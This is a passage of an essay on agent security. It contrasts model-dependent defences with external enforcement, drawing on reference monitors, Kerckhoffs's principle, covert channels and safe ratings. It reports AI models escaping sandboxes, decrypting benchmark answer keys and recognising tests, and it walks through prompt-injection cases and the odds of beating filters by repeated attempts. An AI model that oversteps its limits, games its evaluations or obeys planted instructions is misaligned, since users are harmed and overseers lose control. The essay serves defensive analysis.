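# Security guarantees for AI agents that do not depend on the model's good behaviour

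## AI agents, their attackers and where defences are placed

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as sending mail, running code or browsing the web. An agent's output directly triggers other software, whereas a chatbot's answer has no effect until somebody acts on it. A mistake or a successful manipulation can therefore make an agent leak a contract or delete a folder before anyone has checked its output.

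Developers protect agents in two ways. Much of the research has gone into model-dependent defences, which work only while the model, or a second model that monitors it, behaves as expected. For example, the model may need to resist manipulation, stay honest or lack the skill to find a flaw in the defence. The alternative is external enforcement, in which ordinary software or hardware outside the model limits what the agent can do. This should work even if the model meets none of those conditions. Security researchers disagree about how much more external enforcement can guarantee than model-dependent defences, and what assumptions its guarantees require.

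### How an agent works

The word "agent" has no settled definition, but *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the common core as a model that calls tools in a loop to finish a task described in plain language. The model only takes in text (or images) and produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, does everything else. It combines the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the context, which it gives to the model. The model outputs a proposed tool call, for instance the name of a file-search function and the words to search for. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final answer.

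The model never accesses the disk or the mail server directly. Other software carries out the actions it proposes, so they can be checked before they run. A drawback of the loop is that tool output enters the same text as the user's request.

Suppose Anna asks a mail assistant to send Tom the document he requested at their last meeting. The model's context contains neither Tom's address nor the document's name, so the model proposes opening the meeting notes. The harness opens them and returns the text, which includes Tom's address and his request for the supplier contract. The model then proposes searching for the contract and, once the harness has found it, emailing it to Tom.

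Now suppose an outsider who could edit the notes has added an instruction in white text on a white background. The instruction is for any assistant reading the page to send the contract to a second address as well, supposedly because the auditors need a copy. Anna never sees it, but the model receives it in its context along with her request. If the model follows the instruction, the harness mails the contract to a stranger, and the mail server accepts the message because Anna's assistant is authorised to send mail.

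Prompt injection uses instructions hidden in content an agent reads to make it act against its user, and it works on real products. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a hostile email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email posed as a follow-up about restructuring materials and said the reader's "assistant tool" had full authorisation to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.

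Developers do tell models to ignore instructions hidden in documents, and it helps, but a model has no reliable way to separate those instructions from the user's. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with an older problem in SQL, a language for querying databases. For years, attackers typed SQL commands into web forms and got the databases behind them to run the commands. The cure was the parameterised query, in which the programmer fixes the command first and passes the visitor's input separately, so that the database engine never treats the input as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, including the user's request, a CV and any sentence hidden in the CV. David C thinks prompt injection may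 never get a cure as complete as the one for SQL. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security foundation, was still describing it as an "unresolved problem" in June 2026.

Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not fully protect Anna. Instead of hiding a command, the outsider could change Tom's address in the notes. The model would then follow Anna's instruction using the false address, and the contract would still go to the wrong person.

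### Three attackers

The person who edits the notes is an outsider who plants text and hopes that an agent reads it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as an attack in which a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleads the model.

A user can also be the attacker. A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do something the developer's safeguards are meant to prevent, such as help with a cyberattack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) calls a user's malicious input "direct" prompt injection and planted text "indirect" prompt injection, and many people in the field use the terms this way. It is still useful to distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection, because prompt injection harms the user, while a jailbreak serves the user at someone else's expense.

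Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Fable therefore has the dangerous skills that a jailbreaker is after, and the safeguards are what keep users from accessing them.

The third attacker is the model itself, pursuing a goal its operators did not intend, though "attacker" may sound too strong when the model is only trying to finish its assigned task. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* mentions Claude models doing things nobody had asked for. Some escaped a sandbox (an isolated computing environment that restricts what a program can reach) to complete a task. Others searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, or worked out which benchmark they were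 running on and decrypted its answer key. Similarly, if Anna's assistant lacked permission to open the contract, it might use a colleague's password that it found in an old email. Anthropic's engineers observe that more capable models make fewer plain errors but are also better at finding unanticipated ways around restrictions, so this risk may not shrink as models improve.

The three can be hard to tell apart from outside. If the assistant mails a contract to a stranger, the log entry looks the same whether the cause was a hidden instruction, Anna, or the model's own odd plan. This is a reason to want at least some defences that work without knowing the cause.

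### Where the defences sit

Some defences are inside the model. Developers train it to refuse harmful requests, to counter users who attempt jailbreaks. They train it to rank the developer's and user's instructions above anything it finds in a web page or a file, to counter outsiders. They also try to give it goals and habits that make it less likely to become an attacker itself. Standing instructions in the prompt serve all of these purposes. According to Anthropic, such measures shape only what an agent "tends to do", not what it could do.

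A model's tendency to resist prompt injection can be strong. On a benchmark from the testing company Gray Swan, prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7, a model Anthropic has since surpassed, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. After 100 adaptive attempts, the success rate was 5 to 6%. Whether that counts as good depends largely on how many attempts an attacker gets.

Developers can place learned filters and monitors around the model. These are usually other models, trained to recognise a jailbreak in the user's message, an injection in a web page or a risky step among the agent's proposed actions. They provide a second chance to catch an attack, and a developer can update them without retraining the main model. But like the model, they judge text by learned patterns, and a clever enough text can fool them too. OpenAI reports that filters placed between an agent and the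 outside world do not usually catch fully developed injections, because detecting one means detecting a lie, often without the facts needed to do so. Anthropic's filter for its coding agent, Claude Code, stops roughly 83% of "overeager" actions, which are steps beyond what the user asked for.

Having a human approve each step is another kind of filter. Claude Code originally asked users for permission at each step. In Anthropic's data, users approved about 93% of the prompts, and their attention fell as they saw more of them.

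External enforcement sits between the agent and everything it can affect. A sandbox may hide most of the disk, a network rule may block connections to unknown addresses, and a mail tool may reject certain attachments. These controls apply whatever caused the agent to attempt a forbidden action. Anthropic gives the example of a password that never enters the sandbox, so no outsider, user or inventive model can extract it from there. OpenAI makes the same point with the example of a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Her employer gives her rules but expects that somebody will mislead her anyway, so it has her software limit the refunds.

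External enforcement doesn't prevent every harm. If a user wants instructions for making a weapon, the text itself is the harm, and once the model has produced it, there is no later action to block. About the only options outside the model are blunt ones, such as restricting who gets access at all, as Anthropic does with Mythos. External enforcement works best against outsiders and misbehaving models, where the damage passes through a tool call. For jailbreaks that aim at forbidden text, developers still rely on training and filters.

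### The policy and the parts that have to work

To block forbidden actions, software needs a security policy, which is an explicit statement of which actions and flows of information are allowed. For Anna's request, the policy might allow the assistant only to open the meeting notes and the supplier contract, and to send the contract to Tom's address as listed in the company directory. An authorised person or the application's developer must set the policy, and nothing the agent reads during the task may expand what it allows.

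Controlling which tools an agent may use is too coarse for this, because a policy that allowed the assistant to send mail would also have let it send the contract to the stranger. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do once there. It describes an agent at a gym whose limits specified which booking service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on.

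The right policy also changes from task to task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The tightest policy lets the agent open that issue and write in the comment box, and blocks access to the rest of the site. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the tightest policy is different. A phone app's developer can declare its permissions in advance, but an agent's purpose isn't known until the user types a request.

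The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. For the mail assistant, it would include the operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor, which is the program that checks each proposed action against the policy. Engineers try to keep the set small because a bug in any of these components can leak the contract, while a bug elsewhere should not be able to.

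Whether the model belongs to the trusted computing base depends on the design. If the contract is kept from the stranger only by the model's judgement that the hidden line looks suspicious, then the model is part of that base, and so is any filter whose output decides the outcome. Christodorescu and colleagues count this among the fundamental challenges in securing agents. Processors have a feature that marks regions of memory as data and never runs their contents as code, and much of computer security depends on that feature never failing. They ask the reader to imagine building on a version that works only with some probability. If a checker is right 99% of the time, an attacker can search for the 1% of cases it gets wrong.

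*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, concludes that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and assume nothing about its behaviour. Good behaviour still helps, because it leaves less for the other defences to stop. But the model is also a possible attacker of the trusted computing base, so every interface it can reach has to withstand hostile use, much as an operating system has to withstand malicious programs.

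### The claim, and the doubt about it

"The model has not done X in our tests" and "X cannot happen whatever the model does" are different kinds of statement, though they can sound like weaker and stronger versions of the same assurance.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 makes a test-based claim, that the company had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. This finding is useful, but it covers only the inputs that people had tried so far, and an attacker can try others. Christodorescu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to training. Training a model never to do X gives a guarantee that holds with some probability, and that probability changes with the inputs and the context, which an attacker can choose.

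Parameterised queries don't need to be tested against every string a visitor might type, because their protection against SQL injection doesn't depend on what the string contains. It does depend on the database engine working properly and on the programmer using parameterised queries everywhere. Similarly, a guarantee that holds "whatever the model does" can still fail if the sandbox is broken or the policy allows the wrong thing.

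The claim is that an attacker, or the model itself, can probe a model-dependent defence until it fails, so such a defence can delay a failure but not rule it out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures more narrowly that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on a model to keep instructions and data apart. Both claims concern repeated attempts, so these defences can still be useful when an attacker has few chances. For example, a failure rate of 0.1% may be low enough against a stranger who gets one try at Anna's assistant.

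External enforcement also has difficulty with attackers who keep trying, and the strongest doubt about the approach is that every barrier may eventually fall. Sandboxes are software and therefore have bugs, which agents have become very good at finding. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) reports on a test by the security firm Trail of Bits with OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber. The firm concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine, a simulated computer that engineers commonly use as a sandbox, offers too much to attack to hold a modern agent with hacking skills. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) considers whether sandboxes in general can contain such agents, after agents inside OpenAI broke out of their test environments that year.

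*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that those escapes exposed badly built boundaries and do not show that containment is hopeless. It concedes that good boundaries are hard to build and check, especially around large general-purpose services. The argument may be right, but if every real trusted computing base has a flaw that a capable enough agent will find, then "X cannot happen whatever the model does" holds only until somebody finds that flaw, and external enforcement would also only delay a breach.

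## How computer and physical security define a barrier

Long before AI agents existed, engineers argued about whether barriers only buy time, and their answer depended on the barrier. A delay is a barrier measured by the time, or the number of attempts, that an attacker needs to get past it. A perimeter is a boundary meant to stop every forbidden crossing, no matter who attempts it or how often. Safe makers openly sell their safes as delays. The people who worked out how to protect shared computers in the 1970s wanted a perimeter, and they wrote down the requirements for one.

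### A check that no program can avoid

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and run their own programs on it. Until then it had mostly relied on a barrier around the machine and its users, and on giving everybody inside the same clearance. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the Air Force by a panel of specialists, pointed out that such a barrier does not protect against a malicious user who already has legitimate access.

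The panel proposed the reference monitor, which checks every request to read a file, use a device or start another program. It looks up each request in a table that lists the permissions, such as "read" or "write", that each user and program has for each file and device.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter it can switch it off. The system must always invoke it. And it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

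Anderson presumes that the user is malicious and places all three requirements on the checker, not on the program that makes the requests, so they carry over to agents almost unchanged. A check on Anna's mail assistant must withstand any output from the model, cover every tool call and be simple enough to verify. A second language model acting as a filter fails the last requirement, since nobody can analyse its behaviour on every possible input. It is also doubtful that the filter meets the first, because an attacker can write text aimed at it.

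Ordinary software can fail too. The Honeywell HIS 635 computer had hardware that kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. GCOS could not be relied on to do the checking itself, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and attackers had already succeeded against it in several exercises.

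In those exercises, "tiger teams" of specialists tested systems by attacking them. No known team had yet failed, but Anderson also considered what a failure would mean. The outcome depends on the team's skill, and repairing the holes it finds doesn't show that there are no others. If a team finds nothing, the security state of the system "is unknown". The same is true of a model when a jailbreak test finds nothing.

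Anderson instead wanted designers to prove first that an abstract model of the mechanism is secure, and then that the real system corresponds to the model. Even such a proof would rest on assumptions, for instance that the system correctly identifies its users, that the hardware works, and that nobody planted a "trap door" while building it.

### Principles for building the checker

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), were less hopeful about proving a system secure. A secure system has to prevent all unauthorised use, and proving that it does requires anticipating every possible threat. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder collected design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious.

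Saltzer and Schroeder treat complete mediation as the main foundation of protection. It requires the system to check every access to every object. This is a strict requirement because access can be indirect. To find out whether a user called O'Hara could get at a certain file, for example, one has to check his permissions, then whether he can change those permissions, then whether he can change who may change them, and so on. Similarly, Anna's assistant may have no permission to open the salary file, but it could still get at the contents by editing its own settings or getting a colleague's assistant to open the file. Saltzer and Schroeder were also suspicious of systems that save time by remembering an earlier approval, since the user's authority may have changed since then. An "always allow" button in an agent's approval dialogue carries this risk.

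A system should also refuse access by default and allow only what has been permitted. If a designer forgets to permit something legitimate, a user soon complains, but when something is missing from a list of forbidden things, the system lets it through and probably nobody notices. A learned filter that looks for signs of an attack is closer to a list of forbidden things, and the attacks it misses are just as likely to go unnoticed.

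Least privilege means giving each program and user only the permissions needed for the job. It still helps when other defences have failed. If Anna's assistant can email only the address listed for Tom in the directory, a prompt injection that completely fools the model still can't get the contract emailed to a stranger.

Economy of mechanism, or keeping the design small and simple, is close to Anderson's third requirement. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that it matters especially for security because normal use exposes most bugs but not unwanted ways into a file, which ordinary users don't look for. People have to find these by inspecting the software line by line, which is only practical if the software is small.

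### Secrecy, keys and the three-hour cipher

Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design, a mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on attackers' ignorance of how it works. The idea goes back at least to Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). The second of his six requirements for a military cipher, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, was that the system must not need to be secret, so that it can fall into enemy hands without harm. He thought this requirement was justified even without suspecting clerks of disloyalty, because if many officers carry the codebook, any of them may lose it in any engagement.

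Kerckhoffs's third requirement was partly that correspondents be able to change the key whenever they wish. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, think that people who cite his principle often forget this requirement. Replaceable keys make it practical for the cipher's design to be public, since an army that loses a key can choose another without redesigning the cipher.

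Model-dependent defences do badly by this standard. They rely on attackers not learning which inputs the model or filter gets wrong, but no key keeps those inputs secret. Those inputs are determined by the mechanism itself, so anyone with access to it can look for them, and fixing the errors usually requires more training.

Kerckhoffs also rejected the argument that a cipher only needs to delay the enemy. Some authorities held that wartime orders need to stay secret for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is enough. Kerckhoffs found this plausible at first sight, but he had two objections. Some messages need to stay secret for longer, such as a report from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. And once the enemy has broken one message, he can immediately read every other message in the same key. Changing keys often would help, but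 Kerckhoffs did not trust an army to do this throughout a long campaign.

The point about repeated work applies to jailbreaks. Finding one may take a skilled person weeks, but anyone can then copy it, at least until the developer fixes the vulnerability.

### Keeping data in

So far the aim has been to keep a program away from data it shouldn't have, but Anna's assistant needs the contract to do its job. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to give confidential data to an untrusted program and make sure it passes nothing on to anyone but its caller.

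He imagined a customer running someone else's program, the service, on private data that the service's owner wants to copy. The service could write the data to a file that the owner can read, or send the owner a message. If the system blocks both, the service could encode a few bits in the bill, which the owner has to see. It could also use file locks. Many systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it, so the service can signal a one or a zero by holding a file open or closing it, and the owner's program reads the signal by trying to open the file for writing. With two more files to mark "sent" and "received", the service can send the owner's program a stream of bits.

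In the last leak, the service sends information by alternating between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine receives it by measuring its own slowdown. Lampson called this a covert channel, meaning one that was not meant to carry information. The signal is noisy and may be very slow, but suitable coding gets it through however small the effect on the machine, as long as the effect isn't zero.

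A program that cannot call other programs is safely confined but nearly useless. Lampson therefore allowed calls on two conditions. Anything the confined program calls must be confined or trusted, and the customer who calls the confined program must determine everything it feeds into channels such as the bill or the system load. The operating system may have to slow the program down or make pointless disk requests to hide the program's real activity. If that is too inefficient, the customer can accept some leakage and limit how many bits per second get out.

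Lampson describes confinement as a constraint that somebody imposes from outside on a running program, rather than a property of the program itself. He wanted to be able to confine any program, including one written to escape, so nothing in his scheme depends on the program behaving well.

A guarantee that a program leaks nothing depends on finding all the channels, and Lampson doubted that there would ever be a rigorous way to find them in a system of even moderate complexity. Fixing bugs doesn't solve this, because a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, according to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a paper from the research institute SRI. An agent's legitimate channels can also carry much more data than those of the service Lampson described. He thought a bill in a strict format might leak only a few bits or tens of bits. An email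 has room for a whole contract, perhaps reworded so that a filter doesn't recognise it. Guaranteeing that an agent leaks nothing is therefore much harder than guaranteeing that it never deletes a certain folder.

### Safes and guards

Physical security standards offer a weaker guarantee. The *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), published by ULSE, the standards body linked to the testing company UL, has categories that run from TL-15 to TXTL-60X6. The letters give the kind of attack (TL for tools, TR for torches, TX for explosives), the first number gives the length of the attack in minutes, and X6 means the rating covers the body of the safe as well as the door. Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*, a dealer's guide, describes TL-15 as "a limited degree of protection". A TL-15 or TL-30 safe fails the test if the testers open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole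 through it.

The tests are fairly demanding. Safe and Vault Store, another dealer, explains that the clock stops whenever the tool comes off the safe, so a real burglary would usually take longer than the rating. The testers have the manufacturer's blueprints and can take a safe apart beforehand, so the rating doesn't depend on keeping the design secret, which is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle. The rating is understood to cover only the stated time.

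The delay also depends on the method of attack. For small quantities of controlled drugs, the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024) specifies a safe or steel cabinet that resists forced entry for 10 man-minutes, surreptitious entry for 30 man-minutes, and manipulation of the lock for 20 man-hours. Ten minutes is a short delay, so the rule also requires an alarm that signals a protection company or the police where the quantity and type of drugs make it necessary.

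A barrier that only delays an intruder works only if someone responds before the intruder gets through. The US Defense Department's design criteria, *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), require the time between detecting an intruder and the arrival of security forces to be shorter than the time the intruder needs to do the damage. The current edition, *UFC 4-021-02* (2025), stresses that delay counts only from the moment of detection, so the minutes a burglar spends on a door before anybody knows he is there don't count.

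The 2006 edition gives typical times for a break-in. The table uses the midpoint of each range and assumes 600 feet of open ground, which reproduces the edition's nominal total of 8 minutes 39 seconds.

| What the intruder does | Time needed | Time left at the start of this step |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs the fence | 9 s | 8 min 39 s |
| Crosses open ground at 10 feet per second | 60 s | 8 min 30 s |
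| Breaks through an outer door, window or wall | 90 s | 7 min 30 s |
| Breaks through a hardened inner door | 3 min | 6 min |
| Works inside the room | 3 min | 3 min |

Suppose the guards need five minutes to arrive after an alarm. If a sensor on the fence detects the intruder as he starts to climb, he still has 8 minutes 39 seconds of work left, and the guards arrive with 3 minutes 39 seconds to spare. Now suppose the only sensor is a motion detector in the innermost room. The fence and doors are as strong as before, but the intruder needs only three more minutes when the alarm goes off, so the guards arrive two minutes late.

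In the second case, an inner door that held for six minutes instead of three would not help, because the intruder would spend the extra three minutes undetected. Even the arrangement with the fence sensor fails against an intruder who does everything twice as fast and finishes in about 4 minutes 20 seconds. The ratings always apply to an assumed attacker with assumed tools.

An agent's defences can work as delays in the same way. An imperfect filter is good enough if it catches an attacker's early attempts and raises an alarm, and an operator suspends the agent before a later attempt succeeds. The alarm has to come from an earlier failed attempt because the final step takes almost no time: once a manipulated model has proposed sending the contract, the mail server may deliver it within a second. An attacker can avoid setting off that alarm by buying the same assistant and practising on it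 at home. Anna's company isn't alerted to those attempts, so the time spent on them doesn't count as delay.

### The network perimeter and zero trust

In networking, "perimeter" is used more loosely to mean the line of firewalls between an organisation's own network and the internet. For years, many organisations checked traffic carefully at that line and much less carefully behind it. This was more or less the barrier around everybody that Anderson had found inadequate. He had also noticed that networked computers in 1972 already accepted messages from one another on the "questionable basis" that the other machine was secure, so a malicious user who controlled one of them might compromise them all.

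Firewalls failed against insiders for the same reason. An employee starts on the trusted side, and an outsider can get there with a stolen password or an infected laptop. The firewall may be working as designed, since nothing forbidden has to cross it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described an alternative in *Zero Trust Architecture* (Special Publication 800-207, 2020). Under zero trust, a request is not trusted just because it comes from inside the company's network. One component decides whether to grant access, based on the organisation's policy and information about the user and the device. Another component, placed in front of the resource, enforces the decision. Permission covers a particular resource for a single session and should be no broader than the task requires. This closely resembles a reference monitor spread across a network, operating on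 the principles of complete mediation and least privilege.

Zero trust suits agents because an agent that has read a hidden instruction is in effect an insider, with valid credentials and its employer's trust. Zero-trust checks limit what the agent can reach but do not detect bad intentions, so a policy that is too broad still lets it leak the contract.

### Is encryption only a delay?

A fair objection to this focus on perimeters is that anyone with enough computing power to try every key can break most ciphers. If even encryption only delays an attacker, it may seem unfair to criticise a model's training or a learned filter for doing the same.

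Saltzer and Schroeder use the term work factor for the effort needed to get past a mechanism, compared with the attacker's resources. A four-letter password has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. That many might be adequate against someone typing each guess at a terminal, but a computer that makes a million guesses per second can try them all in under half a second. Twelve random letters give about 9.5 × 10¹⁶ possibilities, which would take the same computer roughly 3,000 years.

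So encryption is often a delay in the strict sense. But the defender can calculate the delay beforehand from a stated guessing speed and the stated assumption that no method is much better than guessing. If computers become a thousand times faster, three more random letters more than make up for it. Kerckhoffs accepted this kind of security in his first requirement, that a cipher be indecipherable in practice, "if not mathematically", though he rejected a cipher that delayed the attacker by only three hours.

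The assumption that there is no shortcut can be false. Lewal, a French general, had declared one family of ciphers practically unreadable, but Kerckhoffs published a new method for reading the most common ones. Still, the assumption is explicit, and open design lets anyone try to refute it without breaking into a real system. The assumption also concerns only the cipher, because the letters in a message can't weaken it, just as the drugs in a safe can't help a burglar open it.

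With a model-dependent defence, the barrier is the behaviour of the model or filter, and the attacker supplies part of the input that determines that behaviour. Nobody has a formula for calculating the attacker's chance of success from the effort spent, as there is for a password of a given length. Developers can measure an attack success rate, but only for the attackers they have tried, which is also the limitation of tiger teams. When the model itself is the attacker, the defence relies on the model it is supposed to restrain.

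The strength of external enforcement is also harder to measure than that of cryptography. Saltzer and Schroeder concede that the work factor of many protection mechanisms can't be calculated, because defeating them by systematic attack may be logically impossible. A correct reference monitor refuses a forbidden request however many times it is repeated. An attacker has to wait for a hardware fault or find a mistake in the implementation, and there is no reliable way to estimate how long that will take. A sandbox with no exploitable flaw therefore has unlimited strength, but we have to assume that most real sandboxes might have one, which leaves their strength unknown.

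The size of the checker matters because people can examine every place where a mistake could be if the mechanism is small enough. An off-the-shelf virtual machine has far too much code for that, so the criticism from Trail of Bits applies to that choice of barrier, but much less to one built to Anderson's requirements.

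## The argument that a model-dependent defence only buys time

The claim that a model-dependent defence only buys time rests on four premises:

1. The defence works only while the model, or the filter that guards it, has some property P, such as ignoring instructions hidden in documents.
2. Somebody can search for cases in which P fails.
3. Attempts are cheap, and each gives the searcher some idea of what to try next.
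4. One success is enough to do the harm.

If all four are true, the defence only delays an attacker, and its strength is the number of attempts needed to get past it. An attacker can search a sandbox just as persistently, but the sandbox may have no hole, and a programmer who learns of one can usually close it for good. Zenity Labs, a group of security researchers, calls software barriers "hard" boundaries and AI ones "soft" boundaries. In Zenity's view, a soft boundary will always have a counter-example, and getting past it doesn't require a bug, as it does with a hard boundary, because the model is working as intended. The claim that there is always a counter-example needs support, and how much it has depends on what P is.

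### What the defence depends on

Most defences against prompt injection depend on the model resisting manipulation, and few people dispute that this sometimes fails. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and wrote that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Christodorescu and colleagues give two reasons why searching for failures works. Model outputs are partly random, so an attack that fails once can succeed when repeated. Models also represent text in a continuous space, which lets an attacker use optimisation to find inputs that look harmless but cause a violation.

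A defence can also depend on the model sharing its operator's aims. This kind of defence can fail during ordinary work, without anyone searching for a failure, because each task is a new situation in which the model might take a forbidden shortcut. If a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, and each task has a one-in-a-million chance of a lapse, there is a 63% chance of at least one lapse on any given day.

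Tests can't easily exclude rates that low. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI's evaluations included a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex. If a model completed a test of that size without a violation, the result would exclude only violation rates above about 1 in 18,000, with 95% confidence. This assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does at work, and some Claude models have identified the benchmark they were running on.

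Some defences depend on the attacker, or the model, not knowing how they work. A company might keep its filter's instructions secret, or not tell the model which of its actions a monitor reads. Kerckhoffs's objection applies here too, since people leak secrets, and a model might come across a description of the monitor in its training data or in a file it opens during a task. Once the secret is out, it helps every later attempt, unlike a random failure that lets through one attempt in a thousand.

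A model may be safe because it lacks the skill to break the defence. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, calls this an inability argument. Testers work out what a model would need to do to cause serious harm, train the model on similar tasks, and show that it still fails. The argument must assume that the model stays incapable for as long as it is in use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected early safety cases to rely on inability, and expected developers to need other arguments once models crossed dangerous thresholds.

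Developers can rely less and less on models being unable to hack. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model averaged 16 steps. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of easy challenges, up from Sol's 14%, and 39% of hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

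This is a problem for external enforcement too, since a sandbox that is secure only because the model can't find its bug is partly a model-dependent defence.

### What repetition does to a small chance

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Attempts | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
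|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 39% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

Cutting p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 0.1% to 0.01% is difficult, and the attacker then needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That may be a serious obstacle for someone typing by hand, but probably not for someone with a script. A perimeter has to achieve p = 0, the only value that keeps the chance of a breach at zero however many attempts the attacker makes.

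The formula applies to a single target. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) checked it against records of repeated jailbreak attempts on versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3, using 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance of success rose with the number of attempts as the formula predicts. The average over all the requests usually rose more slowly, because a small share of them had extremely low success rates and took very many attempts to succeed.

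The average p can therefore mislead. If 100 targets each have a p of 0.1%, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts on each should breach about 63 of them. If instead ten targets have a p of 1% and the other 90 can't be breached, the average is still 0.1%, but the attacker breaches those ten and no more.

Something like this may have happened in Gray Swan's test of Claude Opus 4.7. If a single attempt succeeds about 0.1% of the time, at least one of 100 independent attempts should succeed 9.5% of the time. The measured figure was 5 to 6%, even though the attacker could adapt, but rounding in the 0.1% could also explain the gap. Extrapolating to larger numbers of attempts is risky too. Researchers have used a simple curve called a power law to predict the success rate after a thousand attempts from the rate after a hundred, but *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that the averages do not follow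 a clean power law.

Real attackers also learn between attempts, and this can matter far more than the size of p. A thief guessing a four-letter password who is told only that each guess is wrong may have to try all 456,976 possibilities. If a faulty lock clicks whenever the next letter is right, he needs at most 26 attempts for each letter, or 104 in total. A fifth letter would multiply the maximum number of blind guesses by 26, but would add only 26 to the maximum with clicks. Attackers probing a model often get similar feedback, for example when it starts to comply before refusing. Making successful attacks ten times rarer may then increase the attacker's effort by much less than a factor of ten.

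An attacker can also spread the attempts across many victims. If each hostile document has a 0.1% chance of working and the attacker sends a different one to each of a thousand companies, the chance that at least one assistant obeys is again 63%. If every company receives the same document and uses the same model, the attempts are no longer independent, and the attack may work at most of the companies or at none.

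### Layers that share a weakness

The usual response to an imperfect defence is to add another. If a model follows 1% of hostile instructions and a filter misses 1%, and the two fail independently, only 0.01% get past both. An attacker then needs 10,000 attempts instead of 100 for a 63% chance of at least one success. If one in ten of the attacks that work on the model also get past the filter, the combined rate is 0.1%. If all of them do, the filter adds no protection and the rate stays at 1%.

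Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that if ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. They compared seven techniques for making models safe against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of their weaknesses. Nuclear engineers require layers of defence to be independent, so that no common cause defeats several at once, and *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recommends considering the same rule for AI.

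Independence is hard to get when the layers are all language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a system in which AI models write software, defend it and test it. If all three roles use the same underlying model, the tester tends to overlook the flaws that the builder introduces. Using different models only partly solves this, because across many pairs of models, errors become more correlated as the models become more capable.

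Even layers that fail independently on ordinary traffic may fail together against an attacker, who chooses the input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attacks optimised separately against a model and its guard got past both together. If an attacker can work on each layer alone, beating two layers that each let through 1% of attacks may take closer to 200 attempts than 10,000. A network rule that blocks unknown addresses makes a better second layer, because text that manipulates a model has no effect on the rule.

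### A theorem about cheap filters

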